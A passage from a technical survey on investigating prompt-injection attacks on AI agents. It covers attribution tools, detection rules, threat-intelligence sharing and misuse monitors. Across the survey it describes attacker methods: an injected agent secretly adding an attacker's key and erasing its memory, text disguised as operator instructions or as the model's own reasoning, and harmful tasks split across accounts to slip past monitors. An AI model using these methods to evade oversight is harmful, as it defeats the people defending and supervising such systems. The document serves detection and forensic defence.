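For an agent of this kind, the investigator has to work from the log of its actions. Long sessions make deletion tests harder because an agent repeats what it has read. After reading the hidden sentence, the assistant might write in its plan that it needs to update the supplier's account. If the investigator then deletes the sentence but leaves the plan, the assistant will probably still change the account. The agent has in effect written passage B itself, so the investigator also has to delete everything that followed from the injection.

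Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, built a benchmark of more than 1,300 agent sessions. In each session, they marked one earlier step as the root cause of the behaviour in question. In some sessions with unsafe actions, they also marked the later steps that carried that step's influence forward. Two simple attribution methods, one of them deletion, gave very uneven results across kinds of session. Requiring exactly one root cause makes scoring easier, but it doesn't suit an attack in which either of two copies of the injection would have been enough to cause the action.

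*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover both the source of a harmful action and the chain of steps that led to it. In its example, a user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to a code repository. The download page contains an injection. Between its legitimate steps, the agent adds the attacker's login key to the user's account, opens the user's email, verifies the account and erases its own working memory. The erased memory alerts the investigator.

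AgentTracer starts from that last action and goes back to the user's most recent request. It uses the agent's written reasoning to link each tool call to the information that prompted it. It then compares each call with what the request allowed, checking the kind of action, its target and any conditions. Finally, it traces the unauthorised calls backwards. If they lead to outside content, such as the download page, AgentTracer reports an injection and the line of the log where that content arrived. If they don't, it treats the action as a possible mistake by the agent.

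Researchers tested AgentTracer by mixing 600 successful attacks into five months of ordinary logs, with 1,800 user requests and 9,000 tool calls. In 94% of cases, it found the exact line where the injection arrived. It recovered 90% of the malicious tool calls on average, and 94% of the calls it reported were malicious. Existing tracing methods located the injection 18–54 percentage points less often.

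AgentTracer needs a complete log that the attacker can't alter. The log must include the agent's reasoning, which many applications may not keep. AgentTracer also ignores failed tool calls, although these can show that an attacker was testing a method. Its rules for what a request authorises could miss some frauds. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, Yao and colleagues let that file supply the payee and the amount, so a forged payee in the bill would count as authorised.

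### What each method establishes

| Method | What it can establish | What it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, TracLLM and AttnTrace | Which passages influenced the output | The model's input and output, and a model to run | Whether the passage is malicious, and how it got in |
| PromptLocate | Where the injected words are | The contaminated text | Whether the model acted on them |
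| AgentTracer | Where the text entered the log, and which later actions departed from the request | The request, the agent's reasoning and its tool calls | Whether the agent would have acted the same way without the text |
| ORIGIN | Which function call let the text in | The source code, developers' labels and a log of the main steps | The exact text or file, unless the application logged it |

An investigator could use several of these methods on the invoice case. PromptLocate could mark the hidden sentence, and repeated runs without it could show whether it caused the change of account. Once the sentence is found, the investigator can also search other sessions for similar text. The log already shows that the sentence came in when the assistant opened the PDF, but none of the methods can identify who wrote it.

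### When the text has been reworded, summarised or lost

An attacker's rewording of the injected text has little effect on TracLLM or AttnTrace, because they measure a passage's influence and don't look for particular phrases. It affects PromptLocate more, because its detector has to recognise the new wording as an instruction.

Injected text is harder to trace when the agent rewords it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that examines finished sessions and distinguishes content that an agent passed on from content that only influenced what it did. A simple search will connect a payment to the injected text if the attacker's account number appears in both, but an injected instruction to skip a security check may leave none of its words in any later action.

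When an agent saves what it has read to memory, there can be more steps to trace between the injected text and the harmful action. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of poisoned agent memory, distinguishes persistence, in which the original poisoned entry stays in memory, from propagation, in which the agent writes the poison into new entries or rewrites harmless ones to contain it. After propagation, an investigator who finds a poisoned entry may be looking at a copy, and deleting the original will not remove the other poisoned entries.

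Attribution can still find the responsible record. The TracLLM paper tests it on a healthcare agent that had retrieved 50 records from its memory, three of them poisoned. Deleting the five records that TracLLM picked reduced the strongest attack's success rate from 93% to 0%. But this establishes only which record influenced the agent. If that record is the agent's own summary of a web page, the investigator has to trace the summary in the session that produced it. If each step has a 94% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that both are right is about 88%.

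Asking the agent where a memory came from is a poor way to trace it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out that when several sources share one context, a model can't reliably tell which one a piece of its input came from.

Cai and colleagues traced an attack of this kind in Quivr, the chat assistant among their five applications. Quivr stored an attacker's message in its chat history and later retrieved it while answering another user. The analyst ran two queries for the harmful answer and two for the earlier storage. Both paths went through the same database table, so the analyst could trace the answer back to the function that receives chat messages.

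An investigator would have to trace next month's payment in the invoice case the same way. Deletion tests on the payment session would point to the account number in the supplier's file, and the investigator would then have to trace the session that last changed that number.

The harm from a poisoned memory can't always be traced to a single entry. *DriftGuard* (2026), which measures how much retrieved memories contribute to a change in an agent's behaviour, cites an attack that assembles a harmful whole from fragments that look harmless separately. Shapley values are better for tracing such an attack than testing entries one at a time, provided all the fragments survive.

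If the application didn't keep the injected text, none of the attribution methods can find it, but they may still return a result. TracLLM returns five passages whether or not they include the injected text. Before ranking passages, an investigator should check that the surviving input still leads the model to take the recorded action in at least some runs. If it never does, the cause may be missing from the record, and naming the top-ranked passage would be a guess. ORIGIN works mainly from the source code, so it can still narrow down how the text got in if the firm kept the version that was running at the time.

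## Attack signatures drawn from collections of prompts

An investigator who finds a prompt injection hidden in an invoice will want to search other sessions for it, including versions the attacker has reworded. An exact search will miss the reworded versions, but an attack signature could find them if it describes something all the versions share. The signature's value depends on how much attackers reuse and how often harmless text also matches it.

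### Roccia's four categories

In April 2025 Anthropic published a report on people who had misused its model Claude, including the operators of more than 100 social media bots and a beginner who was building malware. In *Why Prompts Are the New IOCs You Didn’t See Coming!* (SecurityBreak, 2025), Thomas Roccia objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise (IOCs), and in particular none of the prompts, so analysts at other companies had nothing to search for.

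Roccia tried to fill the gap by guessing, with help from AI models, what the prompts might have looked like and writing detection rules for the guesses. Because the rules were based on guesses, as Roccia acknowledges in the post, a company that ran them and found nothing would have learned little about whether the same people had used its systems.

Roccia later sorted indicators of prompt compromise into four categories, which Anvilogic's *When Chat Becomes Compromise* (2025) summarises.

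| Category | What it covers | What an investigator might find |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt manipulation | Injected instructions, jailbreaks, text hidden in comments or code | The hidden sentence in the invoice |
| Abuse of legitimate functions | Ordinary abilities of the model put to a harmful use | A request for a convincing scam email |
| Suspicious patterns | Reused templates, repeated phrases, disguised characters, chained instructions | The same odd phrase in prompts from many accounts |
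| Abnormal outputs | Replies that reveal instructions, passwords or internal logic | A chatbot's confidential instructions in its reply |

The scheme covers more than prompt injection. Someone who asks a chatbot for malware may not be overriding any operator's instructions, but the request still belongs in the second category. The categories also overlap, since a reused injection template fits both the first and the third. The fourth category concerns the model's reply, so a company that stores only prompts can't search for it.

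The second category is the hardest to turn into a signature. For example, Roccia guesses that a fraudster might ask a model to make a job advert sound professional and fluent, but honest recruiters make the same request every day.

### How a NOVA rule works

Roccia created NOVA, an open-source tool that searches prompts with rules modelled on YARA, a format analysts use to recognise malware. Nova Hunting, the project that maintains it, also publishes rules and a database of prompts. NOVA is still in beta, according to its documentation.

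A NOVA rule can contain three kinds of test. Keyword tests look for exact words or for text that matches a regular expression, which is a pattern that allows specified variations. Semantic tests check whether the prompt's embedding is similar enough to that of a reference sentence, according to the documentation of skill-veil, a separate program that runs NOVA rules. The third kind asks a language model a question about the prompt. A condition at the end of the rule combines the results.

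A simplified rule for the invoice case could look like this:

```
rule ChangeOfPayee
{
    meta:
        description = "Text asking an AI system to change bank details"
        severity = "medium"

    keywords:
        $account = "bank account"

    semantics:
        $change = "replace the supplier's bank account with another" (0.6)

    llm:
        $request = "Does this text tell an AI system to redirect a payment?"

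    condition:
        (keywords.$account or semantics.$change) and llm.$request
}
```

The 0.6 is the lowest similarity that counts as a match. The next table gives the results to expect from each test.

| Text in the invoice | Keyword | Similarity | Model's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence telling the assistant to replace the supplier's bank account | Match | Match | Match |
| The same request, with "payee details" for "bank account" | Miss | Probable match | Match |
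| The same request in Polish | Miss | Match only if the embedding model handles Polish | Probable match |
| The same request, encrypted | Miss | Miss | Miss, unless the model decrypts it |
| An honest notice that the supplier has a new bank account | False match | Probable false match | Should reject it, because it addresses people |

The condition matters as much as the tests. This rule requires the model to confirm every match, which should remove most honest notices. But it runs the model only if another test has matched, so it misses the encrypted request even if the model could have read it. The similarity test is also weak on long documents. The embedding of a whole invoice mostly reflects timber and payment terms, and one hidden sentence may hardly change it, so the firm should split the text into sentences first.

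Rewording a prompt defeats some published rules more easily than this one. In an article, the threat-intelligence company dogesec reproduces a NOVA rule for prompts that ask for a program to receive and run commands from another computer. The rule has semantic tests and a question for a language model, but its condition also requires the word "socket", a programmer's term for one end of a network connection, and words from two further lists. A request that describes the same program without those words will not match, even if it passes the other tests. dogesec says that NOVA rules still work after an attacker rewrites a prompt, but that is true only of rules whose conditions don't require particular words.

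Running the keyword tests first saves time. Nova Hunting's *Nova-tracer Skill* gives rough times per prompt of 1 millisecond for the keyword tests, 50 milliseconds for the semantic tests and half a second to two seconds for the language model. On a million stored prompts processed one at a time, these would take about 17 minutes, 14 hours, and 6 to 23 days respectively. The language model is therefore practical only for prompts that a faster test has already selected. It can also follow instructions in the text it is judging, like any other AI tool that reads evidence.

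### Sharing rules in STIX

Security teams exchange indicators in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard format maintained by OASIS. STIX separates observables, which are facts such as the hash of a discovered file, from indicators, which are analysts' judgements that a pattern suggests an attack. A third kind of record links indicators to observables.

STIX has no built-in object for a prompt, so David Greenwood of dogesec proposed an observable that stores a prompt's exact text in *When Prompts Become Indicators*. A separate indicator stores the analyst's confidence and one of Roccia's four categories, and can link to a technique in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. This separation is sensible because an analyst can later revise their view of what a prompt was for without changing the record of its text.

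Greenwood's first version of the indicator matched only the exact text of the prompt. The follow-up article replaced that pattern with a complete NOVA rule, labelled so that other software can identify the tool needed to run it.

If the building firm shares only the hidden sentence, another firm can search for identical text but has to guess which parts of it matter. The rule records the first analyst's judgment that the account number can vary but the request to redirect a payment must be present. The other firm can read the rule, adjust its threshold and run it on last year's sessions.

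The literal prompt is still worth sending because the recipient can use it to test the rule, search for exact copies quickly, or write a better rule. Filigran's *PromptIntel* describes a connector that keeps both the prompt and the rule. It imports records from PromptIntel, Roccia's shared database of adversarial prompts, into the threat-intelligence platform OpenCTI. For each record, it creates an observable containing the prompt's text, an indicator for exact matches, and a NOVA indicator if somebody has written a rule.

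Two companies can run the same shared rule and get different results if they use different embedding or language models. A recipient therefore needs to know which models the rule's author tested it with, but the conversion in the follow-up article has no field for that.

Automatic conversion can also create misleading records. The example record in the follow-up article lists "anonymous researcher" as its threat actor, so the conversion would create an entry for a threat actor of that name. The conversion also copies users' average rating of a prompt into the field for the analyst's confidence. Nobody had rated this prompt, so the confidence would be zero. The most useful part of the record may be its list of six malware hashes, because an investigator who finds the prompt can also search for the files.

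### Reused templates in the 2025 agent competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives some idea of how often attackers reuse text that works. It covers a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI held in March and April 2025, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Almost 2,000 people used direct and indirect injection to try to get AI agents to break their operators' rules in 44 simulated settings. Of about 1.8 million attempts, more than 60,000 succeeded.

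The researchers computed an embedding for every successful single-message attack and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. They linked two attacks if their similarity was above 0.9 and they had different goals, such as leaking a medical record and buying a forbidden item. Attacks linked directly or through other attacks formed a cluster. The researchers then looked at clusters that covered at least five goals and two models and had an average similarity above 0.9.

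Requiring different goals was a good way to find templates, because wording that stays the same when the goal changes is probably the attacker's method. In one template, the attacker only had to replace the harmful request in the middle. That template worked for 58% of the goals on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

Some strategies also recurred with different wording. Many attackers formatted text to look like new instructions from the operator. Others imitated the model's reasoning in a passage that concluded the forbidden action was allowed, or pretended that a new session had begun under different rules.

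A signature for one of these templates would catch many attacks at once. But the researchers note that most successful attacks were closely tailored to one goal and one model. The competition paid people partly for the number of successes, which encouraged them to reuse whatever worked. An attacker trying to steal from one accounts department has less reason to reuse prompts. The clustering covered only successful attacks, so we can't tell from it how many harmless prompts would have come as close to a template.

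### PIAtlas: six parts an attacker can change

Damianakis and Psounis (2026) compared a wider range of attacks in *SoK*. They merged 20 public datasets into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions and created PIAtlas, a classification of how attackers construct them.

PIAtlas holds the attacker's request fixed, for example that an email assistant should send some meeting notes to an outsider, and classifies what else in the text the attacker can change to make the model comply. Damianakis and Psounis identify six parts, each affecting a different decision by the model, and divide them into 34 techniques and 131 narrower forms. They present the six parts as a working approximation. None of the 1,488 categories in 44 earlier classifications required a seventh.

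A language model labelled 8,663 of the attacks and quoted the words supporting each label. Its labels closely matched those that Damianakis assigned to a sample of 300 without seeing the model's answers. About half of the labelled attacks came from benchmarks, and the rest came from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adapt to its defences.

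| What the attacker changes | Example | Benchmarks | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction itself | Cancelling earlier instructions | 99% | 99% |
| The apparent source | Formatting text as a message from the operator | 35% | 76% |
| How legible the text is | Encoding, translating or rewording it | 5% | 69% |
| The reason to comply | Claiming to be the user's manager | 29% | 67% |
| The situation | Asking the model to play a character | 14% | 4% |
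| The form of the response | Forbidding a refusal | 8% | 12% |

The typical benchmark attack changed two of these parts, and none changed more than five. Thirteen publicly reported attacks, including EchoLeak, each changed at most three. Investigators can therefore describe most known attacks with a fairly small vocabulary, which helps them compare cases.

A small set of signatures may not catch most prompt injection attacks. Nearly every attack contains an instruction, but ordinary business emails are full of instructions too. EchoLeak's email phrased its instructions as routine steps for the human recipient, which would not stand out in an office mailbox.

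Attackers in the competition, who faced detectors, also disguised their text more often, in 69% of attacks compared with 5% in the benchmarks. Signatures drawn from the benchmarks would therefore be based on few examples of the attacks a defended system is likely to receive. Some of the difference may be due to the task, since the competition had only one kind of target.

Damianakis and Psounis also tested whether software could group attacks by construction using only their text. They clustered 4,663 benchmark templates by embedding and scored how well the clusters matched the labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An ordinary embedding scored 0.36. The same embedding model scored 0.51 when they instructed it to represent how a prompt was built and ignore the request it contained.

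Even then, the clusters partly followed the wording of each benchmark. Two templates with the same techniques landed in the same cluster 98% of the time if they came from the same benchmark, but only 0.3% if they came from different ones. Pairs drawn at random from the whole set shared a cluster 15% of the time. An investigator who searches for text similar to the hidden sentence will therefore probably find variants from the same source, and could miss versions of the same technique written by someone else. Similar wording also doesn't prove that two attacks have the same author, because people copy published attacks.

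### Detectors that lose accuracy over time

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how a detector's accuracy changes as attackers change their methods. They studied jailbreaks, which overlap with direct prompt injection, using 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones dated from February to December 2023.

The researchers trained a detector on the first month's prompts and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They retrained a second detector every week, using its own classifications of the previous week's prompts as labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this detector caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks over the whole period, and the unchanged one caught 95.8%. Retraining with correct labels was no better than retraining with the detector's own.

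Real attacks may change faster than those in the study. About 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts are random draws from 76 templates that people had shared on a website, each combined with a different harmful request. The researchers estimated each template's popularity from users' votes. Many of the same templates therefore appeared repeatedly in the detector's input. The study also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector and don't try to avoid it.

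The retrained detector did badly on attack methods that were absent from its training data. Piet and colleagues tested it on two such automated techniques, and it caught 10% of the prompts that had drawn a harmful answer from one and 14% from the other. Retraining the detector on its own labels could make this gap permanent, because every attack it misses goes into the training data as a harmless prompt.

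They also built a monitor that tests what a prompt does, regardless of its wording. When a model gives a harmful answer, the monitor replaces the harmful request in the prompt with each of ten others and checks whether the model answers those too. It caught 51% and 79% of the same prompts. It was less accurate than the retrained detector on the original jailbreaks, and it takes too much computation to run on every prompt. But an investigator could use it to find attacks that no signature covers yet.

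### Whether a detector works in another setting

A company that imports a signature will run it on different traffic from its author's. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) tested how well detectors work after such a change. They trained several detectors on the same 694 prompts, then ran them on similar prompts and on three unfamiliar collections. The first mixed harmful requests with ordinary ones. The second mixed injections with harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks, such as "ignore". The third was a standard injection benchmark of 3,986 prompts.

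Some of the detectors used hand-written rules much like signatures. For instance, a prompt scored 3.6 points for trying to cancel earlier instructions and 3.1 for imitating a message from the system, and could lose a point for merely discussing prompt injection. The table shows the share of attacks each detector caught at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Detector | Similar prompts | Harmful requests | Harmless lookalikes | Standard injections |
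|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 28% | 11% | 23% | 4% |
| Word frequencies with phrase flags and rules | 29% | 9% | 1% | 2% |
| RoBERTa, a small language model | 55% | 44% | 11% | 10% |
| RoBERTa with rules | 56% | 46% | 28% | 12% |
| DeBERTa, another small language model | 74% | 34% | 35% | 10% |

Every detector lost accuracy on unfamiliar collections, and the best detector varied by collection. DeBERTa fell from 74% on familiar prompts to 10% on standard injections. The hand-written features were nearly useless in the word-based detector when harmless prompts contained the same trigger words. Simple phrase flags alone cut its catch rate from 23% to 1%. But similar rules improved RoBERTa on the same collection, so they provide some information when a model can weigh it against the rest of the text.

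LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf detector, was uneven in the same way. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught none of the injections in the lookalike collection, but on the standard benchmark it outperformed the best of the researchers' own detectors in the comparison.

These are small experiments. The lookalike collection has 339 harmless prompts, so a 1% rate allows only three false alarms, and DeBERTa's result on it varied widely with the choice of training prompts. The figures are also too favourable, because Akinrele and Gowda set the 1% threshold for each collection using that collection's own results, while a company has to choose its threshold before it knows which prompts are attacks.

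### How rare attacks flood an alarm with false positives

Suppose a company's assistant receives a million prompts a month, of which 100 are attacks. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 90 attacks and 9,999 harmless prompts, so fewer than one in a hundred of its alerts would be real.

| False-positive rate | Real attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Total alerts | Share that are real |
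|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | about 1,090 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | about 190 | 47% |

If each alert takes an analyst five minutes, the alerts in the first row would take about 840 hours a month to review and those in the last row about 16.

The last row is optimistic, because a company usually lowers the false-positive rate by raising the threshold, which also makes the detector miss more attacks. DeBERTa caught only 10% of the standard injections at a false-positive rate of 1%. At those rates, the company would get roughly 10,000 alerts and find ten of its 100 attacks.

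A rate of 0.01% is also difficult to verify. Akinrele and Gowda's largest collection has 1,993 harmless prompts, so a single false alarm is a rate of 0.05%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.01%, a company would have to run the detector on about 30,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm. Those prompts should come from the company's own traffic, since the rate can be different elsewhere.

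Requiring a second sign of trouble can reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose the company raises an alert only if the assistant also changes a supplier's bank details in the same session, and this happens after one in a thousand of the harmless prompts that the detector flags. At the 1% rate, about ten false alarms would remain. The company would no longer receive alerts about failed attacks, although it could keep those matches for later analysis. The calculation also assumes that the two signs are unrelated in harmless sessions. They are related for the ChangeOfPayee rule, because an honest notice about a new bank account can trigger the rule and also lead to a legitimate change.

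### When to use a signature as an alarm or a search term

Suppose the investigator in the invoice case has found forty sessions in which an assistant opened an invoice from the same supplier, and four of them contain some version of the hidden sentence. A signature that catches 90% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate would, on average, flag 3.6 of those four and 0.36 of the other 36, so about nine matches in ten would be real attacks. The same signature produced more than a hundred false alerts for every real one in the company's monthly traffic because attacks were a thousand times rarer there.

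The investigator could also loosen the signature until it flags 10% of harmless sessions. This would add only about three sessions to read and might find the fourth attack.

A signature works as an alarm if it matches something that harmless text in the same setting almost never contains. Text formatted as an operator's instructions is a good candidate for screening supplier invoices, because legitimate invoices don't need it. In a chatbot for programmers, the same signature would cause a false alarm whenever someone pasted in code from an AI application. An exact template from an earlier attack can also work as long as attackers keep using it. A company should first run either kind of signature on its own past traffic to count the false alarms, then retest it regularly with recent attacks.

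Signatures based on meaning, such as ChangeOfPayee, will usually match too much ordinary business to justify an alert on their own. They are more useful to an investigator who already has a set of suspicious sessions, or in an alert that also requires an unusual action. But finding no matches may be only weak evidence that no attack occurred. If a signature catches only one attack in ten, as DeBERTa did on the standard injections, it has about a 66% chance of missing all four poisoned sessions.

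## Experiments on linking prompts across user sessions

An attack signature helps investigators only if they already know something about the attack's wording. To find related sessions with unfamiliar wording, they have to search for something else the sessions share.

In direct injection, an attacker's prompts from different accounts may resemble each other. In indirect injection, the victims write the prompts, which may have nothing in common, but the victims' sessions may share a poisoned document, web page or tool result, or send money or data to the same destination.

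Suppose the building firm also has a chatbot on its website that gives customers their own quotes. The table lists six invented sessions with the chatbot and the staff assistant.

| Session | User | Prompt | What the AI system read | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Website visitor A | Claims to be a manager and asks for another customer's quote | Nothing | Refused |
| 2 | Website visitor B | Claims that head office has approved access to all quotes | Nothing | Refused |
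| 3 | Site manager | Asks what the firm owes for timber | The poisoned PDF | Gave the total |
| 4 | Clerk | Asks the assistant to pay an invoice | The poisoned PDF | Changed the supplier's account and paid |
| 5 | Another clerk | Asks the assistant to pay an invoice | A plumber's invoice | Paid the plumber |
| 6 | Clerk, a month later | Asks the assistant to pay an invoice | A clean invoice from the timber supplier | Paid the thief's account |

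Grouping similar prompts correctly links the two website visitors. But it also groups the three requests to pay an invoice, even though the payment to the plumber was harmless. It misses the site manager, whose assistant read the hidden sentence and ignored it. Searching for the PDF finds the site manager's session and the first payment to the thief, while searching for the thief's account number finds both payments to the thief. The investigator needs both searches to find all three sessions that the attack touched.

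Microsoft's security tools also distinguish direct from indirect injection. *How Microsoft Defender helps security teams detect prompt injection attacks* (Nakibly, 2025) shows one list of users whose prompts Copilot flagged as direct injection and another of files it flagged as carrying indirect injection. According to Microsoft, the audit record also gives the identifier and address of each file or email that Copilot opened. If the log is complete, an investigator can use it to find every session that opened a particular file, even if Copilot flagged none of them.

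A shared source is weak evidence if many sessions use it. Suppose 400 of the firm's 1,000 sessions opened its price list, and two of those 400 and three of the other 600 changed a supplier's account. The rate is 0.5% in both groups, so there is no reason to suspect the price list. If instead 40 sessions opened a PDF, and ten of those 40 and five of the other 960 changed an account, the rates are 25% and about 0.5%, and the investigator should read that PDF first.

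The link can also disappear as information moves between sessions. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a secret from a settings file in one session, summarises it in a weekly digest in the next, and sends it out with a status update in a third. The first and third sessions have no document in common, so an investigator can connect them only through the digest, and only if the application recorded which session wrote it.

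### What the order of events in one session shows

Before linking sessions, an investigator has to decide which ones look suspicious, and the order of events often matters more than any single prompt.

Suppose visitor A had kept trying. The visitor asks what the chatbot can look up, then asks for a named customer's quote. The chatbot refuses, but provides the quote after the visitor rewords the request twice. Until then it had searched only for the visitor's own records, but it now runs twelve searches for other customers' quotes.

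The full sequence shows that the visitor hit a limit, worked around it and then used the result. Taken alone, each event could have an innocent explanation. A new customer might ask what the chatbot can do, a customer's spouse might ask for the quote, and the twelve searches could be a fault.

Nakibly expects determined attackers to adjust their prompts after each failure, as participants in the LLMail-Inject competition did. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports 461,640 attempts by 839 people, or about 550 each. There were 208,095 distinct prompts, so more than half of the attempts repeated an earlier prompt exactly. However, participants faced no penalty for failing, and an attacker who risks losing an account would probably try less often.

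*HoneyRoute* (2026) compares two ways of scoring a conversation. Rules based on accumulated suspicion wrongly flagged 73–97% of the harmless conversations, probably because those in this test stayed just below the alarm threshold throughout. A rule based on whether suspicion rose from turn to turn caught every gradually escalating attack and flagged 0–7% of the harmless conversations. This rule was not needed for four escalating conversations written by people, because the ordinary detector flagged the opening message of each.

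An investigator can also have a model annotate the sequence. *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) describes a "Forensic Agent" that copies each prompt word for word, labels the attacker's apparent strategy, and marks sudden changes of topic and repeated probing. The labels are a model's interpretation, so the investigator should keep them separate from the session history.

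#### The shape of a hijacked session

In indirect injection the user does no probing, and the change appears in the agent's tool calls. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) trained a small model to recognise this change from the log alone. The model labels each step as harmless, the arrival point of an injection, an action that served the attacker, or an injection that the agent resisted. In the invoice case, the PDF text would be the arrival point, and the account change and the payment would be actions that served the attacker.

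An agent may also follow the attacker for a step or two and then return to its task, or carry out several harmless steps before it acts on the injection. A simpler detector based on surface features caught 11% of the sessions in which the agent returned to its task and 17% of those with a delay, while DriftNet caught 99% and 93%. Across all attacked sessions, DriftNet identified the exact point where the injection arrived 98.7% of the time. It raised no alarms in the 218 sessions in which the agent resisted, and flagged 2.9% of harmless sessions that looked suspicious.

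All of these sessions were synthetic and came from a single generator, which left regularities that made them easier to classify. Looking up the people and organisations named in a session was enough to classify 86% of sessions correctly. DriftNet's check for unknown recipients does not rely on this shortcut, but it would not have helped in the invoice case, because it compares recipients with the user's contacts and the supplier was a known contact whose bank account had changed.

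#### Judging requests or actions

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 synthetic agent sessions. In some sessions, a user had split a harmful task into harmless-looking requests, while in others a tool result contained an injection. A language model produced the injection sessions by continuing real runs from AgentDojo.

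The table gives the AUC for four of the monitors, all running on the same model. The AUC is the probability that a monitor gives a random harmful session a higher suspicion score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Split-up tasks | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 0.921 |
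| The whole session so far | The intent behind the requests | 0.960 | 0.521 |
| The whole session so far | The agent's latest action | 0.952 | 0.985 |
| Passages that the monitor has extracted from the session | How suspicious the passages are | 0.953 | 0.990 |

The monitor that judged the intent behind the requests was useless for detecting injections, probably because the "harmless" injection sessions also contained an injection, which the agent had refused to follow. A monitor that reacts to malicious text will flag both groups, since only the agent's actions distinguish them. The benchmark therefore measures whether a monitor can tell successful injections from failed ones, not whether it can find injections in clean traffic.

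Even the monitors that judged actions often reacted to harm that never happened. Most of them flagged 28–48% of the sessions in which the agent refused a split-up task at the first harmful step. They also tended to flag split-up tasks too early. The monitor in the third row caught 94% of them with no more than 10% false positives, but its first flag fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack in only 43%. For injection, the figure was 95%. An investigator can usually trust the flag to point to roughly the right record in an injection case, but should read past the flagged record in a split-up task.

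### Clio: clustering conversations in batches

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find patterns across conversations with Claude, such as similar prompts sent from thirty accounts. An investigator couldn't see such a pattern in a single session history.

Clio first has a model summarise one aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done. It converts the summaries into embeddings and groups them by k-means clustering. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, and the program gives each a provisional centre. It assigns every summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. A model then gives each cluster a title, so that an analyst can browse thousands of them without reading the conversations.

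In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio placed 94% in the correct category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Anthropic found real abuse this way. In one cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together and removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to produce sexual content. A search for fixed strings would have missed some of the prompts in these cases.

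None of the published cases involved prompt injection. Clio also groups conversations by whatever the summary describes, so summaries of users' tasks would group the conversation containing the poisoned invoice with those about ordinary invoices. An investigator could instead ask the model to summarise the instructions to the AI system in the retrieved documents, though Tamkin and colleagues did not test this. They also warn that Clio can't find rare behaviour, such as a single extreme case, or prove that something did not happen. They treat clusters as leads, and Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts based on a cluster.

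*JailbreakHunter* (2024) describes a way to follow up such leads. The analyst starts with groups of conversations, picks out a suspicious one, traces how it developed, and then compares individual prompts with previously reported jailbreaks.

### Brown and colleagues' stateful monitor

Clio clusters conversations after they happen. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stateful monitor designed to find related requests while an attack is still under way. The monitor judges each request together with earlier related requests, often from other accounts.

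The researchers designed the monitor to catch attackers who split a hacking task among several accounts so that no single conversation looks harmful. To test it, they had a supervising model divide each task into pieces that looked like ordinary engineering work and give the pieces to other models in separate conversations. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught about 20% of these attacks. At similar false-positive rates, it caught nearly every attack whose pieces were all in one conversation.

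The stateful monitor handles each request in five steps:

1. A standard monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. The program computes an embedding of the same text.
3. It compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster. It assigns the request to the nearest cluster, or opens a new one if none is close enough.
4. It stores the text and score in the cluster, discards exact duplicates, and ranks the entries by suspicion.
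5. If the request is fairly suspicious by itself, or the cluster has accumulated enough suspicion, a second model reads the request alongside the cluster's most suspicious earlier entries. It then allows or refuses the request.

The rule for choosing a cluster is

*j*′ = arg maxⱼ ⟨*e*, *c*ⱼ⟩,

where *e* is the embedding of the new request and *c*ⱼ is the centre of cluster *j*. The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which multiplies the two lists of numbers position by position and adds the results. For embeddings of length 1, the dot product is the cosine similarity. "Arg max" means the cluster for which this value is highest. If even the highest value is below a threshold τ, the program opens a new cluster.

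#### Six prompts, worked through

Suppose six accounts send prompts to the building firm's chatbot. Each embedding in this example has two numbers, though real embeddings have hundreds or thousands. Let τ be 0.85, and let each cluster's centre be the average of its members' embeddings.

| Prompt | Embedding | Similarity to cluster 1 | Similarity to cluster 2 | Result | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
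| A asks for another customer's quote | (0.96, 0.28) | – | – | Opens cluster 1 | 0.4 |
| B asks how long a loft conversion takes | (0, 1) | 0.28 | – | Opens cluster 2 | 0.0 |
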